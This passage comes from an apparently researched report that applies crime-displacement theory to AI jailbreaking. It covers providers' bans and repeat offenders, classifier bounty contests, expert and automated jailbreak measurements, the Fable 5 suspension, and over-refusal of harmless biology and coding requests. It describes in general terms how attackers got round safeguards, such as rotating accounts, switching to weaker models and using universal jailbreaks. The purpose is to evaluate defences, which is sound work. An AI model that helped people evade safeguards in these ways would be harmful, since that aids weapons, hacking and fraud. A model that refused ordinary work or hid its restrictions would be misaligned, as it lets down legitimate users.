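| Alibaba | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool |
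| Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Banned the consultant's account | The finished surveillance system kept running on local models |

Zhipu and Alibaba were copying the abilities of American models by training their own models on the answers, which is a different offence from seeking prohibited information. But they had to get past some of the same account checks, and Zhipu's staff explicitly chose their new targets because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is clearer evidence of target displacement than the forum discussions, since Anthropic could see both the obstacle and the reason for changing targets.

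The bird-flu case shows why displacement can still leave a provider better off. The researcher planned to give the virus mutations associated with spread between mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its most capable models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones provided mostly clerical help. The operator of the virology platform found a better workaround by sending difficult questions to another company's model. How much help the virologists lost depends on how good that model was, which Anthropic does not say.

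Opening another account seems to be common. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. OpenAI (2025) banned several accounts that it linked to a single Russian-speaking malware developer. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's October report, also describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

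People may use several models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The operators of the dating apps used Claude for the conversations and another company's model to edit the photographs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that offenders may choose different models for different stages of their work.

People probably return less often than these reports suggest. A provider can describe a return only when it recognises the person, and it has little to report about someone who gives up. Someone who comes back undetected or moves to another company looks the same to the provider as someone who gives up. In one case, where neither company could have seen the whole pattern alone, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude.

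### Who gets into the reports

Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse, so a clumsy scammer it banned after two messages is unlikely to appear. Its safeguards also affect what its investigators notice first. The virology investigation, for example, began when a classifier blocked a grant application, and a similar project that triggered no classifier might have gone unnoticed.

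Hughes and colleagues' complaint about security firms with something to sell applies to ThreatDown. Its article on Kriminal carries an advertisement with the claim that readers have "six months to prepare" for AI-driven crime. The article's evidence about Kriminal's suppliers is strong because it comes from Kriminal's own code. The claim that Kriminal gives unskilled people dangerous abilities is weaker because the article includes no test of whether the exploits or dossiers work.

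Anthropic has interests of its own, most obviously when it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. Its admissions that Claude sometimes helped after first refusing, and that one banned operator was back within days, are more persuasive because they reflect badly on the company. Outsiders have also supported parts of its account. Microsoft separately described the method Russian hackers used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi, and journalists had already linked a radio station in the Central African Republic to the Wagner Group before Anthropic banned someone producing propaganda for the station.

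This evidence doesn't show how many people jailbreak models for profit or to cause harm. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a whole government office, and many didn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic gives a rare base rate from its review of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 separate biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

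Counts of uncensored models are much larger but even harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. One person or automated system can account for many of these. Providers could give better numbers by publishing how many accounts they ban for each kind of misuse, how many of those users had tried a jailbreak, and how many they later caught again.

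## Trials of stronger safeguards, paid reporting and approved access

The providers' reports describe what some people did after a refusal or a ban, but not how hard a safeguard is to get past. To find that out, AI companies and the British government have had skilled people attack the models. Because everyone in these trials has agreed to keep trying, a good result shows that a safeguard is harder to get past, but not whether fewer people outside the trial try. Trials of warning messages on pornography sites test deterrence more directly, because researchers count how many people turn back.

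### Two contests to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and prohibited subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a prototype to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classifier checked what users typed, and another checked the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway.

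The researchers recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws). They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

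The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, though it could have been anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers, so the scores probably overstate how much useful help the attackers got.

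The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude alone. But the people in the paid trial spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

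In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The announcement's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out those who didn't pass it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

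The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker who succeeded could pass the jailbreak on to people who would never have found it themselves.

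Sharma and colleagues argue that even a safeguard that sometimes fails can prevent a complicated attack. In a simplified version of their reasoning, building a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The real protection is probably weaker, because an attacker can retry a failed step or ask another model, and the trial did not account for attackers using a textbook or a second chatbot.

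### Cheaper classifiers and fewer refusals

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four designs in succession. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost compared with the older design | Share of production traffic refused |
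|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Newest design, whose first check uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost, which makes the safeguard easier to apply to every conversation. The gain in security is less certain. If the newest design had been as vulnerable as the one before it, there would still have been an almost even chance that attackers would find no more than one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The paper also compares the newest design's refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, although it reports that the older design's rate was already down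 to 0.073%.

Bounty hunters spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. They found none for the third design either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty can therefore miss weaknesses that more skilled or better-equipped people would find.

A jailbreak that works can still leave its user with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. In situational crime prevention terms, this reduces the reward as well as raising the effort. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

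Neither team looked at displacement. Participants were assigned a target and earned nothing for getting the same answer from another company's model, though a real attacker might try that first.

### Expert hours and dollar prices

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

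Protection varies greatly even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the report attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

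By May 2026, safeguards against hacking requests had also become harder to bypass, at least at OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model, much longer than 10 minutes, although the tests may have differed in other ways. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them.

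By the time of its trends report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. This is compatible with the failures in Anthropic's contests. The institute employs specialists and works directly with the companies. Its seven hours are the time one successful attack took, while Anthropic's 1,736 hours are the total for many people, most of whom were never likely to succeed. The two also set different standards for a universal jailbreak.

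Expert time is a good measure of effort only for people who have to find their own jailbreak. The 10-minute attack used one that somebody else had already published. Automation could also make expert time less important. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without a person writing each one.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it automatically combined known types of attack, tried them on four models, and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would cost $58 across all subjects and $24 for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude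 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI concludes that safety depends on the weakest models within reach, because a blocked attacker will probably try several. The prices make switching look attractive, and the virologist in Anthropic's report took blocked questions to more permissive models. But FAR.AI's study didn't observe anyone switching. It also assumed an attacker with FAR.AI's software, so $58 may understate how hard even Grok is for an ordinary user to break.

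OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this tend to favor the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed set of test prompts was written by models instructed to beat earlier versions of GPT, so those versions were bound to do worse. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test.

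OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. This increases the effort for the people most likely to cause harm without restricting other users, as long as those people can't just open new accounts.

### Who takes part in bounties

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first trial, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys, and $55,000 in the public contest. Pay averaged roughly $20 an hour in the first and $15 in the second. However, all $55,000 in the contest went to the four winning entries, and the other 335 participants got nothing.

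A skilled security tester could probably have earned more elsewhere, so many participants must have had reasons other than money for joining, such as curiosity or recognition. Anthropic opened the public contest two days before it offered any prize. If it published how many people joined each day, researchers could see whether the prize attracted more people.

Bounties could redirect people who would have jailbroken models anyway, or they could teach new people to do it. The first trial did some of both. Its participants included experienced contractors who attack language models for a living, academics and "motivated newcomers". Sharma and colleagues don't report the size of each group or what the newcomers did with their skills afterwards. A bounty programme could settle the question by asking applicants whether they had published jailbreaks before, then checking whether they published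 fewer in the following year.

The contests offered little to people who jailbreak for profit. Both covered only weapons, so somebody selling a jailbreak for writing phishing emails had nothing to submit. The top prizes were $15,000 in the first and $20,000 in the second, roughly what WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses received in a month, but winning one required much harder work. HackerOne's newer programme for Fable 5 covers hacking, which is closer to what criminal customers want.

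Some committed jailbreakers refuse on principle to take part, as Pliny did over the secrecy of the data. Anthropic asked participants in the public contest to follow its disclosure policy, and afterwards it named the winners and described their strategies in general terms. Private reporting gives the company time to fix a weakness before casual users can copy it, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of how serious the weakness was and whether it is gone. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the gap and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which does not change how human jailbreakers use their time.

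Nobody seems to have checked whether a bounty on one model draws attackers away from other models or towards them. A participant who discovers a new type of jailbreak can report it to the company that pays and still use it on the model of a company that doesn't.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of partners doing defensive security work.

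On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product.

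The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. The company says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

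Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company also opened the HackerOne programme for Fable 5, promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began setting up a 24-hour team to watch for reported jailbreaks.

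The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had taken steps to address the models' risks and agreed to look for further risks (quoted in Expert Insights, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July (also reported in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations.

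Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Officials may have been more worried about what else the same technique could get the model to do than about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Of these measures, Anthropic's comparison with other models comes closest to checking for displacement. It shows that someone blocked by the new classifier could have got the same result from another model, even an older Anthropic one. The classifier may therefore have prevented little harm from this technique, and Anthropic admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. But the comparison did not track where Fable 5's users went. The 19 days when the model was unavailable would be a good period to study,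 because people misusing it had to stop, wait or switch to another model.

The company has since proposed a way to score the severity of jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker public models can already do the same thing. The proposal therefore accounts for displacement, at least in principle, by giving less weight to jailbreaks whose users have an easy alternative.

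### Refusals of harmless requests

The burden of wrongful refusals falls on people whose work resembles something dangerous, so averages across all traffic understate it. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most people will rarely notice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate biologists, because it preferred that to delaying the model for everyone.

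In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in testing this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mainly helps people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers still can't use Fable 5's full abilities.

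The next version brought a similar change for programmers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says people using its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the hacking safeguards. Part of the drop comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Refusing that work used to be correct and would now be a mistake, so the 60% doesn't measure accuracy alone.

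Passing a request to a weaker model may also annoy people less than refusing it. That would fit the finding in *Let Them Down Easy!* that partial compliance drew the least negative reactions. The user still gets an answer, but one that is less useful for causing harm.

Users have to know when a safeguard is limiting the help they get. Fable 5 originally restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling the people affected. Anthropic estimated that this affected only about 0.03% of traffic, but it apologised and made the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Cornish and Clarke had defended situational prevention partly by arguing that many of its measures are unobtrusive. This case suggests that an unobtrusive safeguard can provoke people more than an obvious one if they discover it and feel deceived.

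OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. If frustration leads people to jailbreak, these changes should reduce the number who try. None of the published figures tests this, because they cover refusals and not what users did next. A provider could test it by giving an improved classifier to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing how often each half tried to get round a refusal. Comparing how many users in each half cancelled their subscriptions would also give a rough sign of whether refusals drive users to other models.

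### Access for professionals and adults

Approved access is meant for people who should get help that a model rightly refuses to the public. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-5.6 for security work, which completed 95% of security researchers' requests in one test, while the standard version completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). A researcher limited to the standard version would have had a strong reason to jailbreak it.

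Anthropic runs two approved-access schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers access to certain models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, lets biologists use Mythos 5.1 for professional research. When Anthropic released that model, it had only just enrolled the first biologists, and Mythos was available only to organisations in the United States.

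Approved-access schemes remove an excuse for jailbreaking from people who qualify. A student, a hobbyist or a researcher in a country outside the scheme may be just as harmless but have no approved route. Rejection could strengthen their feeling that the rules are unfair. Approved accounts also become valuable to criminals, who already steal and resell ordinary ones, so providers have to check what people do with their access as well as who they are.

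Completing more requests for approved users does not show that approval prevents jailbreaks. Neither company seems to have published how many approved users had been jailbreaking its models or using a competitor's, or how many stopped once they had permission. A company could ask applicants about their past use on the application form. To estimate how many stop after approval, it could compare people it approved early with similar people still on the waiting list.

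Adult fiction is a much larger source of jailbreaks than biology. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company then postponed the change. The change depends on telling adults from children. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter rules for anyone the company knows or predicts to be under 18, including a ban on romantic role-play.

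Allowing adults to generate sexual content would remove the main reason for many of the role-play prompts on FlowGPT, and perhaps reduce demand for uncensored models. It would not satisfy people who want sexual content involving real people or children, and some adults might rather use a jailbreak than prove their age. Launching an adult mode would be a useful test of whether displacement can be reversed, since people who left for companion chatbots or uncensored models would have a reason to come back.

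### Warnings to people looking for prohibited material

The best evidence on whether a message can make people stop comes from criminologists who set up fake pornography websites. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) describes a trial in which one such site offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned 528 men who tried to visit the site to three groups. One group went straight to the landing page. The other two groups first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, one as text and the other with an animation.

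| What the man saw first | Share who then tried to enter the site |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text warning | 43% |
| Text warning with an animation | 38% |

The text warning cut attempts to enter by more than a quarter, and the animated version by more than a third. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two. Because the researchers assigned the men at random, the warnings are almost certainly why fewer of them tried to enter. The warnings didn't make the fake site any harder to enter, so some men who could have entered chose not to. The classifier trials can't provide this kind of result.

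The trial is one of a series. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings on 419 people who were trying to visit a fake site for "barely legal" pornography. Richard Wortley is the researcher who persuaded Cornish and Clarke to take provocation seriously. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) used a similar site and 474 young men to compare warnings about consequences with offers of confidential help. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in crime prevention, rates the messages as effective, based on more than one study.

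Pornhub tried something similar on its real website in Britain from 2022. People who searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse saw a warning, often with a chatbot that offered to connect them to a confidential helpline. The University of Tasmania's evaluation, published in 2024, found that such searches fell during the trial. The trial was more realistic than one on a fake website, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the fall, because it had no randomly chosen comparison group that saw no warnings. Other changes to the site or its visitors could have contributed.

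The main gap in this evidence is again that it doesn't measure displacement. A man who left the fake site and immediately looked for another would count as deterred, and so would someone who moved from Pornhub to a site without warnings. The men in the 2022 trial had also shown only mild commitment. They had clicked on an advertisement for free pornography, and four in ten of those who saw no warning turned back anyway.

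Warnings may work less well on jailbreakers. The messages in these trials told men that they were close to committing a serious crime, but most jailbreaks only break a company's terms of service. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, many people who had seen a chatbot display its policy had still tried to get round a refusal at some point. The pornography trials seem most relevant to illegal requests, such as those for sexual images of children, where a provider could truthfully give the same warning.

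A chatbot company could run a better trial than the criminologists could, at little cost. It could randomly assign users to see a plain refusal, a refusal that explains the law, or one that points to approved access, then count how many tried again in the following week. To find out whether users who didn't try again had gone to another model, it would need its competitors' cooperation, or volunteers willing to share their history from every chatbot they use.

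## Whether prevention displaces crime: evaluations in physical places

The trials of safeguards and warnings did not show where people went after they gave up. Criminologists have studied the same question for decades with burglars, drug dealers and robbers, usually by counting crimes around a protected place as well as in it. They have found that displacement happens but rarely cancels out the reduction in crime, and that crime often falls in neighbouring streets too. The evidence is good on whether offenders move from one street to another, but much weaker on whether they change their method, target or type of offence.

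### The case that offenders simply go elsewhere

The old objection to situational prevention combines two beliefs, which the criminologist Barnes separates. The first is that displacement makes prevention pointless because just as many crimes happen as before. The second is that displacement is inevitable, the "hydraulic" view that Clarke argued against in 1980. Research that portrayed offenders as mobile and able to commit many kinds of crime made the second belief more plausible.

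Nick Tilley, another criminologist, answers with a thought experiment. If all existing security disappeared, crime would presumably go up, but it would stay the same if offenders committed a fixed amount of crime whatever the obstacles. This rules out the extreme version of the objection, that all prevented crime is displaced, although most of the burglaries a particular lock prevents could still happen elsewhere.

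Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, and 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took a failed attempt as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day, though they might have tried again the next day. People's predictions about their own behaviour can also be wrong.

### Suicide after Britain changed its gas

Some of the best-known evidence on substitution concerns suicide, where the motive can be much stronger than a thief's. The gas that British homes used for cooking and heating once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s and 1970s, the industry gradually replaced it with nonpoisonous gas for commercial reasons. Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third.

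Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew applied this finding to crime in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). If many people who would have killed themselves with gas did not find another method, it is hard to maintain that every thwarted car thief will find another car. The case is also unusually easy to interpret, because nobody changed the gas to prevent suicide, so the change was not part of a wider prevention campaign that could explain the fall in suicides.

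Scotland and the Netherlands also removed the poison from their gas, but their overall suicide rates did not fall in the same way. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew examined whether people there had switched to other methods. They concluded that suicides by other methods were rising at the same time for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit of the safer gas.

That conclusion is harder to establish than the English one, because displacement would also produce a rise in other methods. It would be more convincing if the rise had begun before the gas changed, or had occurred mostly among people who had rarely used gas. The comparison with crime is also limited, because a suicidal crisis can pass and someone who survives it may never be in the same danger again, whereas a burglar who needs money this week will probably need it next week.

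### Which offences can replace one another

Cornish and Clarke use the choice-structuring properties of each option to explain why even a determined person might not take the next one available. They applied the idea to suicide and gambling as well as crime. Two offences can serve the same purpose but make very different demands. Picking a pocket and robbing a shop both produce cash, but the first takes practised skill and the second takes a willingness to threaten somebody. A pickpocket who can no longer work at a good railway station may therefore have no interest in robbing a shop.

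On this theory, people commit crimes for commonplace things such as money, sex and excitement, which they can often get legally or do without, so an offender's needs do not determine the crime. Offenders also have reason to specialise in what they already do well, as long as the opportunities, drawbacks and benefits stay stable. To predict displacement, an analyst would list what an offence offers and requires, then look for a similar offence that the same people know about and are able to commit.

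The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* uses motivation, familiarity and opportunity to assess how likely displacement is. People who steal to pay for an addiction are more likely to switch than casual offenders, and people who want money are more likely to switch than people acting out of anger, whose motive may disappear with the situation. Offenders also prefer places, targets and methods they know, so displacement becomes less likely as the alternatives become less familiar, a pattern the criminologist John Eck called "familiarity decay". Displacement also requires a suitable alternative. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will probably not travel to a distant one.

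Several cases fit the theory. After a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, was closed, observers saw none of its dealers at the other drug market where people claimed they had moved. That market was much smaller and sold heroin. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that offenders switched to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery.

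These cases do not test the theory, because it is easy to explain afterwards why two crimes were poor substitutes. In a stronger test, researchers would use the properties of several offences to predict which one would increase, then introduce a preventive measure and check the prediction. In 2014, reviewers found few studies, if any, that had done this.

### The Jersey City study

Most evaluations are designed to test whether an intervention reduced crime, and look for displacement as an afterthought. Weisburd and colleagues designed a study to look for displacement, and first published the results in 2006. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes it as the first the researchers knew of with displacement as a primary outcome. They chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a high concentration of drug and violent crime and the other a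 centre of street prostitution. The police concentrated unusually heavily on both while the researchers monitored the surrounding streets for displaced crime.

Disorder fell in both the targeted areas and the areas around them. Prostitution and drug activity followed a similar pattern, although the drug results could have been due to chance. The researchers had looked for displacement where it seemed most likely, but instead found signs of diffusion, meaning that the benefits had spread to nearby areas.

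The researchers also spent time with offenders and interviewed them. Sellers of sex and drugs were reluctant to set up again somewhere else. Some thought other areas were too risky because other offenders controlled them. Moving would also have meant rebuilding the business in a less familiar place. These sellers stayed mainly because their trade depended on a particular location, rather than because of the police.

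Matthews (1990) reached a similar conclusion in a study of street prostitution in London. After the authorities closed streets to through traffic and the police stepped up enforcement, few of the women seemed to move to other areas. The obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth the trouble. Many had not been committed to prostitution and had seen it as an easy way to make money, so they quit when it became harder and riskier.

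By 2014, reviewers knew of only these two evaluations in which researchers had asked offenders about moving, and both concerned street markets. A burglar has no regular customers or selling spot to defend, so may find it easier to move than offenders in those markets. People who have left are also harder to find, so the interviews could overstate how many stayed.

### How evaluators measure displacement

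Without interviews, an evaluator has to infer displacement from counts of crime. Bowers and Johnson proposed a standard method, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003), and used it to study 21 burglary prevention schemes in northern England. It requires crime counts from three areas:

- A is the target area, where the preventive measure operates.
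- B is the nearby area, or buffer, where displaced crime seems most likely to go.
- C is a control area, which provides a check on general trends in crime.

With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it starts, the quotient is:

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The top half of the ratio is the change in nearby crime relative to the control area, and the bottom half is the change in the target area's crime relative to the same control. Suppose burglaries in the target area fall from 100 to 60, while those nearby rise from 50 to 56 and the control area stays at 200. The top half is 56/200 − 50/200, or 0.03. The bottom half is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.2. Dividing the top by the bottom gives −0.15, so displacement offset 15% of the gain. The measure prevented 40 burglaries in the target area, but 6 more took place nearby, for a net reduction of 34.

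Changing the numbers shows how to interpret other values:

| Target area | Nearby area | Control area | Quotient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 56 | 200 to 200 | −0.15 | Displacement offset 15% of the gain |
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 56 | 200 to 224 | 0 | The nearby rise only matched the general trend |
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 40 | 200 to 200 | 0.25 | Diffusion added a quarter to the gain |
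| 100 to 60 | 50 to 100 | 200 to 200 | −1.25 | Displacement more than cancelled the gain |
| 100 to 98 | 50 to 56 | 200 to 200 | −3 | The target barely improved, so the quotient is unreliable |

In the second row, burglary rose by 12% in both the nearby area and the control area. Without the control area for comparison, a resident of the nearby area might blame its six extra burglaries on the scheme next door.

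As the last row shows, when crime in the target area has hardly changed relative to the control, the denominator is close to zero, and a few extra crimes nearby can produce a very large quotient. If it has not changed at all, the quotient is undefined. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area, since a measure that prevented no crime could not have displaced any. Some later researchers prefer to subtract the changes instead of dividing them, which avoids the problem and gives a number of crimes rather than a ratio.

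Choosing the nearby area is also difficult. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, warn against drawing a ring of fixed width around the target. A park, a river, a busy road or the edge of a gang's territory may stop offenders from going further, and an area that extends past such a barrier will include crimes unrelated to the measure. An area that is too small will miss offenders who went a little further. They applied the quotient to a 2005 police operation in Camden, New Jersey, that put extra uniformed patrols in high-crime areas. Crime fell markedly there, and the surrounding area seemed to benefit too.

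### What reviews of many evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention projects, the kind of measure closest to a chatbot's safeguards. Many projects examined more than one form of displacement or more than one place, which produced over 570 separate observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center's summary breaks the results down by type:

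| Type of change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (about 36%) | 5 (16%) |

Although the totals for displacement and diffusion were nearly equal, diffusion was more common only for changes of place. For the other four types combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Evaluators may have looked for the rarer types mainly when they had a reason to expect them, which would raise the displacement figures. Even so, the claim that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement is based on studies of neighbouring streets.

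To measure how much crime moved, which a count of this kind does not do, Guerette and Bowers calculated a quotient for the 13 studies with enough data. When crime did move to nearby areas, the amount was smaller on average than the reduction in the target area. An updated review in 2012 reached much the same result with a different statistical method.

Earlier reviews had also found that displacement was usually limited, but they did not find that it was rare. In 1993, Eck examined 33 studies and found substantial displacement in only three. In 1994, Hesseling examined 55, of which 40% reported no displacement and the rest reported at least some.

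Bowers and colleagues (2011) reviewed evaluations of police operations in small areas, such as crackdowns and directed patrols, rather than situational measures. They found 44 suitable studies, mostly American, and 39% of these reported displacement to other places. But the evaluators had looked for displacement much more often than for diffusion, and more than half of the studies had no control area.

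The reviewers therefore pooled the 16 studies that had counts for target, nearby and control areas. Some studies offered several sets of figures, so the reviewers calculated a best and a worst case. Their results imply that crime was 13% to 28% lower in the target areas, and 4% to 12% lower in the nearby areas, than the trend in the control areas would predict. The 4% reduction could easily be due to chance, so the safest interpretation is that crime nearby did not go up. Only five of the 16 studies assigned police operations to areas at random, and the apparent benefit nearby shrank when researchers compared the nearby areas with their own control areas.

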